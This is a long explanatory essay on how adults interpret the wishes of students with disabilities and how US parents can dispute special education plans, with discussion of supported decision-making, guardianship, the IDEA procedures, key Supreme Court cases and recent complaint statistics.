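These medical standards mostly concern adults. In a 1980 essay, the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future". Children cannot yet exercise some rights, such as choosing an occupation or a religion, but adults can violate those rights in advance by closing off the options. Parents and the state should therefore hold such rights in trust until the child grows up. One of Feinberg's main examples was a 1972 Supreme Court case in which Amish parents won the right to take their children out of school after eighth grade.

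For Tess, this puts the focus on what she will be able to choose later rather than on whether the laundry is good for her. It favors letting her try several kinds of work and adding more words to her board. It counts against a plan that prepares her only for the laundry, even if she were happy there. But her parents could also use it to argue for persistence, because if Tess refuses every workplace now, she may have few choices left when her schooling ends.

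Critics such as the philosopher Claudia Mills have replied that no upbringing can keep every option open. Learning one skill leaves less time for others, and a child who samples everything may never get far enough into anything to care about it. This matters for a student with only a few years of school left. Feinberg also assumed that the child would grow up to run their own life. Tess may never be able to do that, and someone with profound disabilities is very unlikely to.

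The idea can still be defended in a more modest form, in which adults protect the choices a person can realistically be expected to make and avoid deciding too early which choices those are. Tess will probably be able to choose among workplaces she has tried, so the adults should let her try several. This doesn't settle whether they should take her back to the laundry on Thursday.

### Interpreting what she wants

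Another approach comes from Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it, so it does not bind American schools. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 1* (2014) reads Article 12 as giving every disabled person full legal capacity, however limited their ability to make decisions. Under this reading, states must provide support and abolish guardianship. If people cannot determine what an adult wants after significant efforts, they must follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than the adult's best interests.

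The committee's rejection of best interests applies only to adults. For children, another article of the convention makes best interests a primary consideration, while also giving them the right to express their views and have adults take those views seriously according to the child's age and maturity. Tess's parents could therefore appeal to her best interests the day before her eighteenth birthday but not the day after, although nothing about Tess would have changed.

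In *Giving substance to ‘the best interpretation of will and preferences’*, Skowron (2019) applies "best" to the process of interpretation, which must respect the person's rights as well as the facts. Skowron argues that accuracy alone is not enough, because interpreting people also changes them. When a teacher shows Tess a picture of a greenhouse, she may come to want something she had never considered. If staff wear her down until she stops protesting, her preferences will have changed too. In either case, an observer could later report accurately that she goes to work willingly.

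The committee lists fear, aggression, threats, deception and manipulation as warning signs of undue influence. A teacher who told Tess that the bus was going to the swimming pool would be deceiving her, even if she enjoyed the laundry once she was inside.

To interpret Tess's refusal honestly, the team would start with what else they know about her. Perhaps she folds towels happily at home but covers her ears near a vacuum cleaner. The best interpretation might then be that she objects to the noise of the dryers, not the work. The team could offer her the same job in a quiet room. If she still sat down outside, they would have better reason to think she didn't want the job.

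Bailly retells a much harder case from a study of supported decision-making. Neil, a man with profound intellectual disabilities, had pneumonia and might have lived longer with a permanent tracheostomy, a breathing hole in the neck. His supporters remembered how frightened he had been of one three years earlier, and they also had his mother's video and the diary from the house where he lived. They decided against the operation, and he died a few days later with his parents beside him.

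Neil's supporters relied on evidence that other people could check, which most proxies don't do. But the video could show only that he had hated the tracheostomy, not that he would rather die than have another. This makes it harder to accept that the decision was Neil's own, though it may well have been right.

### A mental prosthesis or a partner

The philosophers Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis argue that such a decision can be the person's own. They compare a supporter, whom they call a trustee, to an artificial leg, which does some of the work of running although the runner is still the one who runs. Similarly, they say, a trustee can do part or even all of the thinking needed to form a person's idea of a good life without replacing that idea with the trustee's own. Everyone forms such ideas with other people's help, so on this view people with profound disabilities only need more of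 it. They also hold that a good trustee keeps their own personality out of the process.

Silvers and Francis also want the trustee to imitate the missing ability rather than replace it with a different one. They compare this to sprinting, where runners may race on artificial feet but not on wheels. McCarthy and Howard reply that wheels are unfair because the other runners lose, whereas nobody loses if Tess gets a kind of help that others do without. They also doubt that supporters should try to keep their own feelings and opinions out of the help they give. Tess may want her aunt's help because her aunt is fond of her and has opinions about jobs.

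McCarthy and Howard therefore see support as a collaboration between two people. The supporter can contribute ideas and judgment but must not dominate, meaning the supporter must not have the power to commit the person to decisions that ignore how she sees the world. Her "evaluative perspective," as they call it, consists of lasting attachments, interests and dislikes, and she does not need to be able to defend it in argument. A decision counts as one that Tess endorses only if her supporter can justify it publicly in terms of her perspective, she has had a chance to contest both the decision and the supporter's role, and her behavior does not look like an objection. She should also get regular chances to accept or reject the supporter, and she can reject the supporter without giving a reason.

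The laundry placement clearly fails, because sitting down on the sidewalk is an objection. Her parents cannot dismiss the objection by saying that deep down she wants to be independent. They could have tried that argument under substituted judgment, which lets a proxy rely on what the person would want under other conditions.

This approach is weakest for a student who doesn't object. A boy who goes wherever an adult leads him would seem to accept any placement, but he may have stopped protesting because adults ignored him for years. Requiring others to justify the decision from his perspective protects him somewhat, but only if he has shown enough of that perspective for them to recognize it. McCarthy and Howard accept this limit and say that their account applies mainly to people whose activity clearly shows what matters to them.

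### When support claims too much

Barclay's objection concerns decisions beyond that limit and starts from a distinction by the philosopher Daniel Groll. Suppose Bob, who is fully able to decide, refuses a feeding tube, and his surgeon says she has decided not to insert it because he doesn't want it. Bob could fairly answer that it was never her decision. His refusal should end her deliberation about what is good for him, as an order would. Groll calls a will with this authority structurally decisive. If a surgeon instead weighs everything about a patient's welfare and the patient's wishes determine her decision, those wishes are only substantively decisive. Barclay counts only the first arrangement as supported decision-making, because in the second someone else is deciding, however kindly.

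Barclay describes Rose, a fifty-year-old woman with cognitive disabilities who had lymphoma. She was terrified of doctors and thought her legs hurt because people shot at them when she went out. The people around her explained the illness and the treatment many times, but she kept refusing treatment. They concluded that they had supported her and must respect her decision, and she died of the cancer.

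Barclay does not argue that doctors should have forced chemotherapy on Rose. A surrogate might also have refused it, because it would have been an ordeal for her, but would have had to weigh the loss of her life. Treating Rose's refusal as binding, although she did not understand what was wrong with her, meant that nobody had to weigh that loss. Given how often health services neglect people with cognitive disabilities, Barclay thinks that treating her refusal this way implies that their lives matter less.

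The prosthesis account has a different problem, which Barclay illustrates with Steve, who is blind and has profound intellectual disabilities. Eating is his one great pleasure, but he is losing the ability to swallow and often chokes. A feeding tube would probably keep him alive but take that pleasure away. Nobody knows which he would choose, or whether he could form a view. A trustee would have to present an answer as Steve's own, though Steve may not have chosen the trustee and cannot dismiss one the way a runner can take off a prosthetic leg. For Barclay, claiming such access to Steve's mind is disrespectful because it assumes that little in it is hidden from others. A surrogate can admit to not knowing what Steve wants and then decide based on his welfare.

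Supporters can also be humble, which answers the charge of arrogance. Skowron reports that the Canadian group that suggested the words "best interpretation" to the UN committee claimed only that some interpretations are better than others. Neil's supporters could have said the same. But this doesn't help when no interpretation is much better than another, as with Steve.

Defenders can also point out that once the law allows others to decide for some people, courts and families tend to let them do so for many who could have decided with help. Barclay concedes that this has happened widely and that surrogates' own interests and values often cloud their judgment. This is the strongest reason to keep surrogate decisions rare. But calling every decision the person's own doesn't remove the power of the people around them. Bailly notes that critics worry it makes a bad decision harder to challenge,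 because the decision will count as the patient's choice and not the supporter's.

Doctors would hesitate to accept a refusal of treatment from any patient who thought that pain from a tumor came from gunshots, so equal treatment would have meant the same hesitation for Rose. This counts against the further reply that equality requires letting her refuse treatment for foolish reasons because people without disabilities may do so.

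Barclay's argument works for decisions like Steve's, and probably for Rose's, but such decisions are a small part of most lives. Barclay agrees that even people with profound disabilities can often have the final say about food, music and who looks after them. Tess's placement is closer to these everyday matters, because she has tried the laundry and refusing it puts her in no danger. Her refusal should end the placement in its present form. She may not grasp the larger question of whether to keep looking for work for her, and if her parents answer it, they should say that the decision is theirs.

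### When the student turns 18

IDEA lets states transfer the parents' rights to the student at the age of majority, which is 18 in most states. Tess will then decide whether to consent to her plan or dispute it, unless someone makes another arrangement. The main arrangements differ in who has the final say.

| Arrangement | Who decides about the student's education | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
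| Transfer of rights | The student; the school still sends required notices to the parents | Nothing beyond reaching the age of majority |
| Supported decision-making agreement | The student, with help from chosen supporters | A state that recognizes such agreements, and a student able to make one |
| Educational representative | A parent or another suitable person | A finding that the student cannot give informed consent about education |
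| Guardianship | The guardian, if the court's order covers education | A court ruling that the student lacks capacity |

Guardianship can reach far beyond school. Bailly describes a New York case in which a mother sought guardianship of her 26-year-old daughter, Chantel, who was healthy and looked after herself day to day. Chantel objected to her mother having power over end-of-life decisions and had said she would want to be kept alive. The courts gave her mother that power anyway, holding that Chantel did not appreciate what such decisions involved. The National Council on Disability, a federal advisory agency, has warned of a "school-to-guardianship pipeline", in which schools routinely point parents toward guardianship as a student's 18th birthday approaches.

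In 2015 Texas became the first state to recognize supported decision-making agreements by law, and others have followed, including New York in 2022. New York's law presumes that adults can make one unless they already have a guardian. They need only understand that they are voluntarily making an agreement with supporters they have chosen. Neither a diagnosis nor an unusual way of communicating counts as evidence that they can't. Tess might well qualify, but Steve almost certainly would not.

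Under a formal agreement, Tess would not have to prove that she understood each later decision. A clinic or bank would have to accept her decisions unless it had substantial cause to expect serious and immediate physical or financial harm. This exception would let someone question a decision like Rose's. But New York does not let a person with a guardian make such an agreement, so a family that chooses guardianship at 18 may rule out this option. Bailly suggests allowing informal agreements within guardianship, so that supporters could help the person make some decisions while a court still watched for abuse.

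The UN committee would not accept that compromise. It originally listed three features of substitute decision-making: the person loses legal capacity, someone else can appoint the decision-maker, and decisions follow the person's supposed best interests. A correction then changed the "and" in this list to "or" (United Nations, 2018). Read literally, the definition now needs only one of these features, so it covers even a court-appointed guardian who always follows the person's wishes. Few governments have gone so far. In 2025 the committee was still criticizing Finland for the large number of disabled people under guardianship, according to the International Disability Alliance (2025).

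### Does support change decisions or lives?

There is little evidence either way, especially for people of Tess's age. Downs, Keeley and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives on the essential skills of healthcare decision making*, searched for studies of any design that tested ways of helping young people with neurodevelopmental disabilities make health decisions. They found one, an evaluation of an online tool for mental health services. Its researchers asked the professionals what they thought of the tool but did not ask the young people or their families.

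There is more research on adults, but it answers different questions. Casey, Trayer and colleagues (2023), in *Experiences and perceptions of everyday decision-making in the lives of adults*, reviewed 81 papers on adults with intellectual disabilities and the people who support them. Sixty-nine were qualitative and only seven purely quantitative. Qualitative research can describe what supporters do, from enabling people to controlling them, but it cannot show whether people would have decided differently or lived better without support. *Exercising autonomy* (2023), a review of programs that help these adults direct their own lives, found only 12 studies published between 2000 and 2020. It concludes that such programs can improve everyday experiences and build people's skills in making choices.

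Evaluations of pilot schemes for supported decision-making have generally been favorable, but the schemes often left out people with more severe disabilities and people who had nobody to support them. The evaluations therefore provide the least evidence about the people for whom the choice between support and guardianship is hardest.

In *Supporting informed clinical trial decisions*, McCormack, Wylie and colleagues (2019) ran a randomized trial of a digital tool to help people with intellectual disabilities decide whether to join medical research. A better study of supported decision-making could use a similar design. It could randomly assign families to receive either help with a supported decision-making agreement or the usual advice, then follow the young adults' choices and well-being for several years.

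Having real options may matter as much as having a supporter. In *Decision-Making Opportunities*, Esteban, Arias and colleagues studied 54 people with intellectual and developmental disabilities and extensive support needs, before and six months after they moved to ordinary homes. The researchers identify opportunities to make decisions as a key part of moving toward independent living. If the laundry is the only job on offer, Tess can only accept it or stay home, even with an excellent agreement and three devoted supporters.

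For now, the case for supported decision-making rests on the person's right to decide and the known harms of guardianship. These reasons may be enough to justify it, but nobody can yet promise Tess's parents that it will make her happier.

### When the school shapes the wishes

All these standards involve discovering a person's wishes or interests and then serving them, but a school also changes them. If teachers spend four years praising Tess for folding neatly and discouraging her from leaving the room, she may choose the laundry at 21 and seem content. Her team could then truthfully say that it was following her preferences. Philosophers call preferences "adaptive" when they have narrowed to fit the available options, and they disagree about how much weight such preferences deserve.

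Feinberg saw a version of this problem in his own proposal. Parents cannot simply ask what the future adult will want, because how they raise the child helps determine it. He answered that a child always has some tendencies of her own. Parents can begin with the ones she already shows, and as she grows she can play a larger part in shaping herself. For Tess, that would mean starting from what already holds her attention, such as music or plants, and letting her reactions guide what comes next.

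A school cannot avoid the problem by leaving Tess's preferences alone. A girl who was never taught to use a picture board has fewer ways to form and express her wishes, and those wishes are no purer than Tess's. Adults also cannot rely on Tess's later approval, because successful manipulation would produce approval too. A more useful test is whether a goal leaves her better able to refuse. Teaching Tess to ask for a break might improve her attendance as much as training her to sit quietly, but only asking for a break gives her a way to object.

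According to the Institute of Education Sciences, *Whose Future Is It Anyway?* is a 36-session course that teaches students with intellectual disabilities to make decisions, set goals and take part in planning for adult life. Such a course encourages students to value directing their own lives, which isn't a neutral aim, since some families care more about living and deciding together. But a student who has learned to set goals is better able to reject that ideal than one who has never heard of it.

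The goals a team writes this year therefore affect what the next team can learn about the student. If Tess's plan includes trying four workplaces and learning a sign for "stop", next year's team will know how she reacted to each job, and she will have a clear way to turn one down. They will learn little beyond her folding speed if the plan's only goal is folding towels faster.

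## What can parents do when they disagree with the school?

Tess's parents and teachers disagreed among themselves about what her refusal meant. IDEA's procedures are meant for simpler disputes, with the parents on one side and the school on the other.

Suppose Ruby is nine and has dyslexia. At the start of last year, she read 40 words a minute aloud. Her plan set a goal of 90, and she reached 55. The school now proposes a goal of 70 and a cut in her small-group reading lessons from five a week to three. Her mother wants to keep the goal of 90 and the five lessons, and to have a teacher trained in a structured phonics program. Ruby doesn't like the lessons because she misses art for them.

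### Consent at the start, objection afterwards

Under U.S. Department of Education rules, the school needed consent from Ruby's mother before Ruby's first special education lesson. If she had refused, the school could not have asked a hearing officer to overrule her. She can still withdraw her consent in writing at any time, without giving a reason. However, the department's *Assistance to States for the Education of Children With Disabilities* (2008) explains that consent covers special education as a whole and not any particular service. Withdrawing it would therefore end all of Ruby's special education, so her mother cannot use it to prevent the loss of two lessons.

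In most states, once services have begun, the school can put a revised plan into effect over a parent's objection unless the parent challenges it. Some states, including California and Massachusetts, generally require the school to get a parent's agreement to later plans too.

One reason to limit the veto is that a parent who could block every change could keep a child on an outdated plan for years. When the department proposed letting parents withdraw consent, many commenters objected even to that and said the whole team should decide. The department answered that the law gives only the parent the power to consent. But Ruby's mother can hardly use this power, because if she withdrew consent, Ruby would lose the lessons her mother is trying to save.

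The first protection for Ruby's mother is written notice. The eCFR's *Procedural Safeguards Due Process Procedures for Parents and Children* requires the school to send this notice a reasonable time before it changes a child's services or refuses to change them. The notice must give the school's reasons, the tests and records it relied on, and the other options the team considered and rejected. Ruby's mother should learn from it why the school thinks three lessons are enough and why it won't provide the phonics teacher. The requirement makes it harder for the school to cut services without telling her, and it commits the school to an explanation early. The notice is free, but it doesn't stop the change.

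If Ruby's parent requests a due process hearing before the cut to Ruby's lessons takes effect, the stay-put rule keeps her current placement in effect until the case ends, unless both sides agree otherwise. Courts usually use the last plan in effect to determine the current placement, so her five lessons would probably continue, though a smaller change might not count as a change in placement. Asking for mediation or filing a written state complaint would not keep the placement in effect.

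The Supreme Court enforced the rule strictly in *Honig v. Doe* (1988). A 17-year-old in San Francisco with an emotional disability had choked a classmate who taunted him, then kicked out a window. The district tried to expel him, arguing that Congress could not have meant schools to keep dangerous students in class during a dispute. The Court refused to create that exception, because Congress had wanted to end schools' power to exclude disabled children on their own authority. Schools could still suspend a student for up to ten days or ask a judge to order a removal. Congress has since allowed schools to move a student for up to 45 school days in cases involving weapons, drugs or serious injury.

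Stay-put keeps a child from losing services during a dispute, but it also keeps a bad plan in place. Ruby would keep five lessons with the same teacher, in a program where she gained only 15 words a minute in a year. Her mother could get the phonics teacher during the case only if the school agreed or a state-level hearing officer ruled for her. After such a ruling, the new placement would become the protected one during any appeal.

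### Ways to settle it without a hearing

Ruby's mother has several other options. She can try them in any order, but she can go to court only after a hearing decision. The time limits below are the federal ones as of August 2026.

| Step | Who decides | Time limit | Cost to the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written notice | The school | A reasonable time before the change | None |
| Independent evaluation | An outside examiner reports, and the IEP team decides what to do | The school must respond "without unnecessary delay" | None if the school pays; otherwise often thousands of dollars |
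| Facilitated meeting | The IEP team | Set by the state, if it offers one | Usually none |
| Mediation | The parent and school, if they agree | None, but it may not delay a hearing | None |
| Written state complaint | The state education agency | File within 1 year; decision within 60 days | None |
| Due process hearing | An impartial hearing officer | File within 2 years, unless the state sets another limit; 30 days to settle, then 45 to decide | Any lawyer and experts |
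| Court | A judge | File within 90 days of the decision, unless the state sets another limit; no deadline for a ruling | Filing fees, and any lawyer |

An independent evaluation is often the most useful first step. If Ruby's mother disagrees with the school's evaluation, she can ask the district to pay for one by an examiner it doesn't employ. The district may ask why she objects, but she doesn't have to answer. The district must either pay or request a hearing to defend its evaluation. She can get one evaluation at public expense for each school evaluation she disputes.

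Suppose the examiner finds that Ruby can sound out short words but guesses at long ones, and recommends daily phonics lessons. The team must consider the report but may reject the advice. Even so, the school is no longer the only source of expert evidence about Ruby, and her mother can use the report at a hearing.

If the last meeting went badly, an outside facilitator might help. The facilitator keeps the discussion on track, and the team still makes the decisions. Federal law doesn't require states to offer facilitators, but CADRE, a national center on special education disputes, reports that many states have adopted ways to resolve disputes early. A facilitator can help when others talk over a parent, but is less useful when everyone has listened carefully and the district still won't pay for a trained teacher.

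In mediation, a neutral person helps the two sides reach a deal. Both must agree to take part, and the state pays. Ruby's mother and the school might settle on four lessons, a trained teacher and a check on her reading in January. The Alabama State Department of Education's *What is mediation?* points out that the parties can tailor the remedy to the child because they write it themselves. A signed agreement is legally binding, which makes it closer to a true contract than the IEP. Neither side can later use what the other said in mediation as evidence. This makes it safer to admit a mistake, but it also means that another family with the same complaint may never hear how Ruby's was resolved.

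A written state complaint suits a different kind of problem, such as missed lessons. If Ruby's mother discovers that the school gave only three of the five promised lessons each week last fall, she can report this to the state education agency, which must investigate and decide for itself whether the school broke the law. Under eCFR's *State Complaint Procedures*, any person or organization can file a complaint, even from another state. If the agency finds that Ruby missed services, it must address what she is owed, for instance through make-up lessons. It must also address future services for other disabled children, whereas a hearing about Ruby would normally help only her.

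The complaint costs the parent little because the state investigates, but the parent also has less control. The agency decides whether to visit the school, and nobody cross-examines the teachers. The agency must also set aside any issue already before a hearing officer. According to a federal guidance document on Wrightslaw, the U.S. Secretary of Education does not review the agency's final decision, whereas the loser of a hearing can go to court. An investigator can count missed lessons fairly easily, but deciding whether 70 words a minute is too low a goal for Ruby takes more judgment. For that, her mother may prefer a hearing, where she can question the school's experts herself.

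### The hearing, and who has to prove what

Ruby's mother requests a hearing by filing a due process complaint that describes the problem and proposes a solution. The school must meet with her within 15 days and bring someone who can commit the district to a settlement. It cannot bring its lawyer unless she brings one. If they sign an agreement, either side has three business days to cancel it.

If the parents and the district don't settle, a hearing officer hears the case and decides it. The officer must know special education law and cannot work for the district or the state education agency. Each side can call witnesses, question the other side's witnesses, and block any evidence that the other side didn't disclose at least five business days before the hearing. The decision is normally due within 75 days of the complaint, but the officer can extend the deadline if either side asks.

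The result of a hearing may depend on who has the burden of proof, meaning who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. When Brian Schaffer, a Maryland boy with learning and speech disabilities, left his private school, his parents and the public school district disagreed about the plan the district offered him. The hearing officer found the case close, put the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. After a federal judge said the burden belonged to the district, the same officer reconsidered, found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents.

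In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the Supreme Court put the burden of proof on whichever side asks for the hearing, which is usually the parents. Justice O'Connor wrote that the opposite rule would treat every plan as invalid until the school had defended it. She added that parents can inspect the school's records and obtain an independent evaluation. In dissent, Justice Ginsburg argued that the district should carry the burden because it has the legal duty to offer an appropriate education and far better access to evidence and witnesses.

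Ginsburg's argument is stronger in a case like Ruby's. One outside evaluation is valuable, but it doesn't match what staff learn from teaching her every day for a year. The burden of proof also adds to the effect of the consent rules. In most states the school can cut the lessons and wait, so the mother has to request the hearing and prove her case. In California, if she refuses a part of the plan that the school thinks Ruby needs, the school must request the hearing and therefore bear the burden. Some states, including New York and New Jersey, go further and put the burden on districts by law in most cases.

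A hearing can also be expensive. If Ruby's mother wins, a court may order the district to pay her lawyer's reasonable fees, but under *Arlington v. Murphy*, a 2006 Supreme Court decision, the court cannot make the district pay for her expert witnesses. If she rejects a timely written settlement offer and then wins nothing better, she generally cannot recover fees for work done after the offer, unless she was substantially justified in refusing it. A parent who brings a case to harass a district may have to pay the district's legal fees. These rules discourage pointless litigation, but they also pressure parents to accept mediocre offers.

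### When the school decides before the meeting

Ruby's mother may believe that the meeting never mattered, because the proposal for three lessons was already typed when she sat down. The law lets staff prepare a proposal in advance, but it forbids them from making the final decision before the meeting, a violation lawyers call predetermination.

In the leading case, *Deal v. Hamilton County* (2004), the parents of Zachary Deal, a young autistic boy in Tennessee, had been paying for one-on-one teaching based on applied behavior analysis, which breaks skills into small steps and rewards each one. They said he was doing well and asked the district to pay for it. A federal appeals court found that the district had an unofficial policy of refusing such programs, partly because it had already invested in a different one. Staff let the parents speak at meetings, but nothing the parents said about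 Zachary could have changed the outcome. The court held that this denied the parents a meaningful part in the decision and thereby denied Zachary an appropriate education.

If an administrator told Ruby's mother that the district never pays for that phonics program, whatever the child needs, she would have a similar case. Her case would be much weaker if the team read the independent evaluation, discussed it and still preferred its own program. Under the federal rules, a procedural mistake counts as a denial of appropriate education only if it impeded the child's right to that education, significantly impeded the parent's participation, or deprived the child of some educational benefit.

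The rule therefore works best against a district that admits to a fixed policy. Staff who have already made up their minds can still appear to listen and refuse the request later. The Florida parents who complained that schools had written the plans beforehand would have needed evidence that staff were unwilling to change them.

### What a court asks of a plan

A court can also consider whether the plan is good enough. The first Supreme Court case on this question concerned Amy Rowley, a deaf first grader in Peekskill, New York, who read lips very well. Her school offered a wireless hearing aid, an hour a day with a tutor for the deaf and three hours a week of speech therapy. Her parents, who were also deaf, agreed to parts of this but wanted a sign-language interpreter in her academic classes. A federal judge found that Amy did better than the average child in her class but understood considerably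 less than she would if she could hear. The judge ordered the interpreter, and an appeals court agreed.

In 1982 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision. It told judges to ask whether the school had followed the law's procedures and whether the plan was "reasonably calculated to enable the child to receive educational benefits". For a child in regular classes, the plan should generally aim at passing marks and promotion to the next grade, both of which Amy was already achieving. The law did not require schools to maximize a child's potential, and judges were not to impose their preferred teaching methods. The majority also thought that good procedures would usually produce good plans.

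Justice White wrote in dissent that Amy understood less than half of what people said in class. He argued that, by the majority's reasoning, a school could satisfy the law by giving a deaf child "a teacher with a loud voice", because she would get some benefit from that.

The majority had declined to set one test for all children, and passing marks were little use as a standard for a child who could not work at grade level, such as Endrew F. After fourth grade, his parents moved him from his Colorado public school to Firefly Autism House, a private school, where he made significant progress. Six months later, the district offered a plan that did not differ meaningfully from his old one, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2017). His parents asked the district to pay the private tuition and lost at every level below the Supreme Court. The last of those courts required only a benefit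 that was "merely more than de minimis", or slightly more than trivial.

In 2017, all eight justices who heard *Endrew F. v. Douglas County School Dist. RE–1* rejected that test. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision requires a program that is "appropriately ambitious" for the particular child. When the case returned to the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, that court quoted the new standard, under which a plan must aim at "progress appropriate in light of the child's circumstances". It ruled for Endrew's parents in 2018, when he was nearly grown up.

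People disagree about how much the decision changed. In *Will High Court Ruling Raise Expectations for Special Ed.?* (Samuels and Walsh, 2017), school groups said that most districts already exceeded the new standard. Zirkel (2026) finds that news coverage described either a dramatic rise in the standard or no significant change, depending on whether it sided with parents or districts, while law professors were generally more moderate.

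The new wording would probably help Ruby's mother argue for a higher goal. The school chose 70 because Ruby gained 15 words last year and might gain 15 again. Her mother could reply that this assumes the teaching will work no better than before. The Court said judges may expect a school to give a convincing explanation of its choices, so the school would have to explain why faster progress was unrealistic. A judge still couldn't use the standard to determine whether the right number is 70, 80 or 90. In *Rowley*, the Court warned judges against choosing teaching methods, which favors the school in the dispute over the phonics program unless the evidence shows that Ruby won't make adequate progress without it.

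Going to court also takes much longer than a plan lasts. Amy's parents challenged her 1978–79 plan, and the Supreme Court ruled in June 1982, after she had finished fourth grade. The justices noted that court review nearly always takes more than nine months, so judges must be able to examine a plan that has expired. If Ruby's case took as long as Amy's, she would be about 13 when it ended. A judge could then order make-up teaching or repayment of any private school fees her mother had been able to pay in the meantime.

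### Whose dispute is it?

Children have the right to an appropriate education, but parents nearly always bring the case. Jeff and Sandee Winkelman, the parents of an autistic boy in Ohio, went to federal court without a lawyer because they could not afford one. An appeals court said they could not continue that way, because the claim belonged to their son and people who aren't lawyers may not represent someone else. In *Winkelman v. Parma City School District* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parents have enforceable rights of their own under IDEA, including the right to have their child receive an appropriate education. The Winkelmans could therefore argue for that right themselves.

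The ruling matters to any family without money for a lawyer. It also made it easier to treat parent and child as one party. The consent rules treat them the same way. In 2008, several people objected that the right to an appropriate education belongs to the child and that parents should not be able to give it up. The U.S. Department of Education replied that the law presumes parents act in their child's best interest. The right to have the child present at a hearing also belongs to the parents. If a child has no available parent, the district must appoint a surrogate whose interests do not conflict with the child's, a requirement that does not apply to actual parents.

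In *Rowley Revisited*, Amy Rowley (2008) described what the case was like for her. When she was in kindergarten, the school tried an interpreter for two weeks, and he reported that she didn't need him. The Supreme Court repeated this in its account of the facts. Amy remembered being frightened of a very tall man dressed in black. She was five, nobody else in the room wore black, and she didn't understand that he was signing what the teacher said. In first grade she told her tutor that she understood everything her teacher said. She later explained that she said such things so the visitors would go away and school would return to normal.

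These are childhood memories, published almost thirty years later by someone with a stake in the story. But the tutor's diary from February 1979 records the conversation. In it, Amy also says that she does not understand the stories in the library, or films, very well. The adults had her behavior and her own words as evidence, but the dispute had distorted both. The school also gave her intelligence tests so often that, by her account, her scores rose because she remembered the pictures.

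In third grade, after her parents had won in the lower court, Amy had a skilled interpreter. She could follow her classmates' conversations and tell them at recess that she wanted to play kickball. Her parents had been right about what would help her, which supports the law's reliance on parents. The dispute was still hard on her and her family. Her brother changed schools because of the hostility, and when the family decided to move, the district put a legal claim on their house to recover its costs. Amy answered "Not at the expense of my children" when asked whether she would go through it again for her own deaf children.

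Ruby's mother may be right about the five lessons too. If asked to choose between five lessons and three, Ruby would side with the school, but only because the lessons conflict with art. Moving them to another hour might remove her objection without reducing her teaching. A mediator could suggest this in a few minutes if Ruby had told one of the adults why she minds, but the federal dispute rules do not require any of them to ask her.

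## Who wins disputes, and who never brings one?

If Ruby's mother took the dispute over reading lessons to federal court, she would probably lose. Districts have won most recent rulings on whether a plan offered an appropriate education. But few disputes reach federal court, and most parents never start one.

### Counting complaints

*Special Education Disputes Are Increasing* (Bateman, 2026) reports that people filed 10,610 written state complaints in 2024–25, up from 9,927 the year before and 4,186 in 2020–21. The figures come from CADRE, which compiles counts that states report to the federal government. States finished 78 percent of the complaints within the 60-day limit, compared with an average of 92 percent between 2014 and 2022. When they issued a report, they found a violation 59 percent of the time.

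Requests for mediation also reached a record 13,197, and 7,336 mediations took place. The two sides reached agreement in 67 percent of mediations when nobody had requested a hearing, but in only 32 percent when someone had. Bateman suggests that mediation may work better early in a dispute. That is plausible, but families who have already requested a hearing probably disagree more deeply with the district, which would make agreement harder at any stage.

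New York accounts for the entire 38.6 percent national drop in due process complaints in 2024–25. The state had more than 68 percent of the country's complaints the year before. It then moved many of its cases, which concern the rates New York City pays for certain services, out of the due process system. New York's count fell by 16,389, while the national total fell by 15,496. Complaints in the rest of the country rose by 6.7 percent. These figures imply that New York still had over 40 percent of the total after the change.

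Other states differ almost as much. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, compared them in *Special Education* (2019). In 2016–17, Washington, D.C., had 252 due process complaints for every 10,000 students in special education, and Nebraska had fewer than one. Differences in the quality of plans are unlikely to explain a gap that large. Small practical changes can also affect the numbers. Staff in one state told GAO that complaints doubled in the five years after the state put its complaint form online.

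### The jump in 2025–26

State complaints, which are free and don't require a lawyer, have since risen much faster. In a survey of 31 states, the Council for Exceptional Children's *States Report an Increase in Special Education-Related Complaints* (2026) counts 7,907 in 2024–25 and 11,523 in 2025–26, a 46 percent increase. Mediation requests in those states rose by 4 percent and hearing requests by 2 percent.

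Arundel (2026), in *Special education state complaints jump nearly 50%*, reports that the survey's organizers think cuts at the U.S. Department of Education's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) may be one cause of the increase. OCR investigates disability discrimination in schools. It does not enforce IDEA, but a child who is denied services may have a claim under both IDEA and discrimination law. In 2025 the Trump administration closed seven of OCR's 12 regional offices and laid off half its staff, according to K-12 Dive, though more than 260 employees were due to return that fall. OCR had about 12,000 open cases at the time of the cuts, half of them involving disability, according to ABC 17 News. In the Associated Press' *Families of kids with disabilities warn Education Department changes could break* (2026), parents were still describing waits of months or longer.

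Marcie Lipsitt, an advocate in Michigan, told K-12 Dive that she had filed about 12 state complaints in six months, more than in the previous 12 years, because the federal office was "basically closed for business". In the surveyed states, complaints rose by 3 percent in the school year when the cuts began and by 46 percent in the next, which is consistent with her explanation.

But the cuts cannot explain the earlier growth, since the national count had already more than doubled between 2020–21 and 2023–24. *Parents are filing more complaints about special education in CT* (Allen, 2026) reports that experts pointed to parents' better knowledge of the law and, in some cases, their use of AI. Maryland's complaints have tripled since 2022, and *Why have special education complaints in Maryland increased 200% since 2022?* (Richman, 2026) names a single advocate in Montgomery County as one possible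 factor. If one person can noticeably change a state's total, the total is weak evidence about whether its schools are getting worse.

### How often districts win

The best-known figures on outcomes come from Perry Zirkel, a scholar of special education law. Hsin describes Zirkel's 2023 study of 58 post-*Endrew F.* federal court rulings on whether a plan offered an appropriate education. Districts won 51 of them, or 88 percent. In Zirkel's newer analysis, *The Impact of Endrew F*, districts won about 80 percent of rulings over the six most recent full years. The difference is small for a sample of 58, since five more losses would have lowered the earlier figure to 79 percent.

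The Supreme Court's tougher wording seems to have changed little in the lower courts. Other researchers cited by Hsin found hardly any effect on parents' chances, even in regions where courts had used the weaker standard the Supreme Court rejected. The attorney William Moran looked at cases in which a court reviewed a decision made before *Endrew F.*, and the earlier decision stood about 90 percent of the time, according to Disability Scoop's *Schools Continue To Win Most Special Ed Disputes*.

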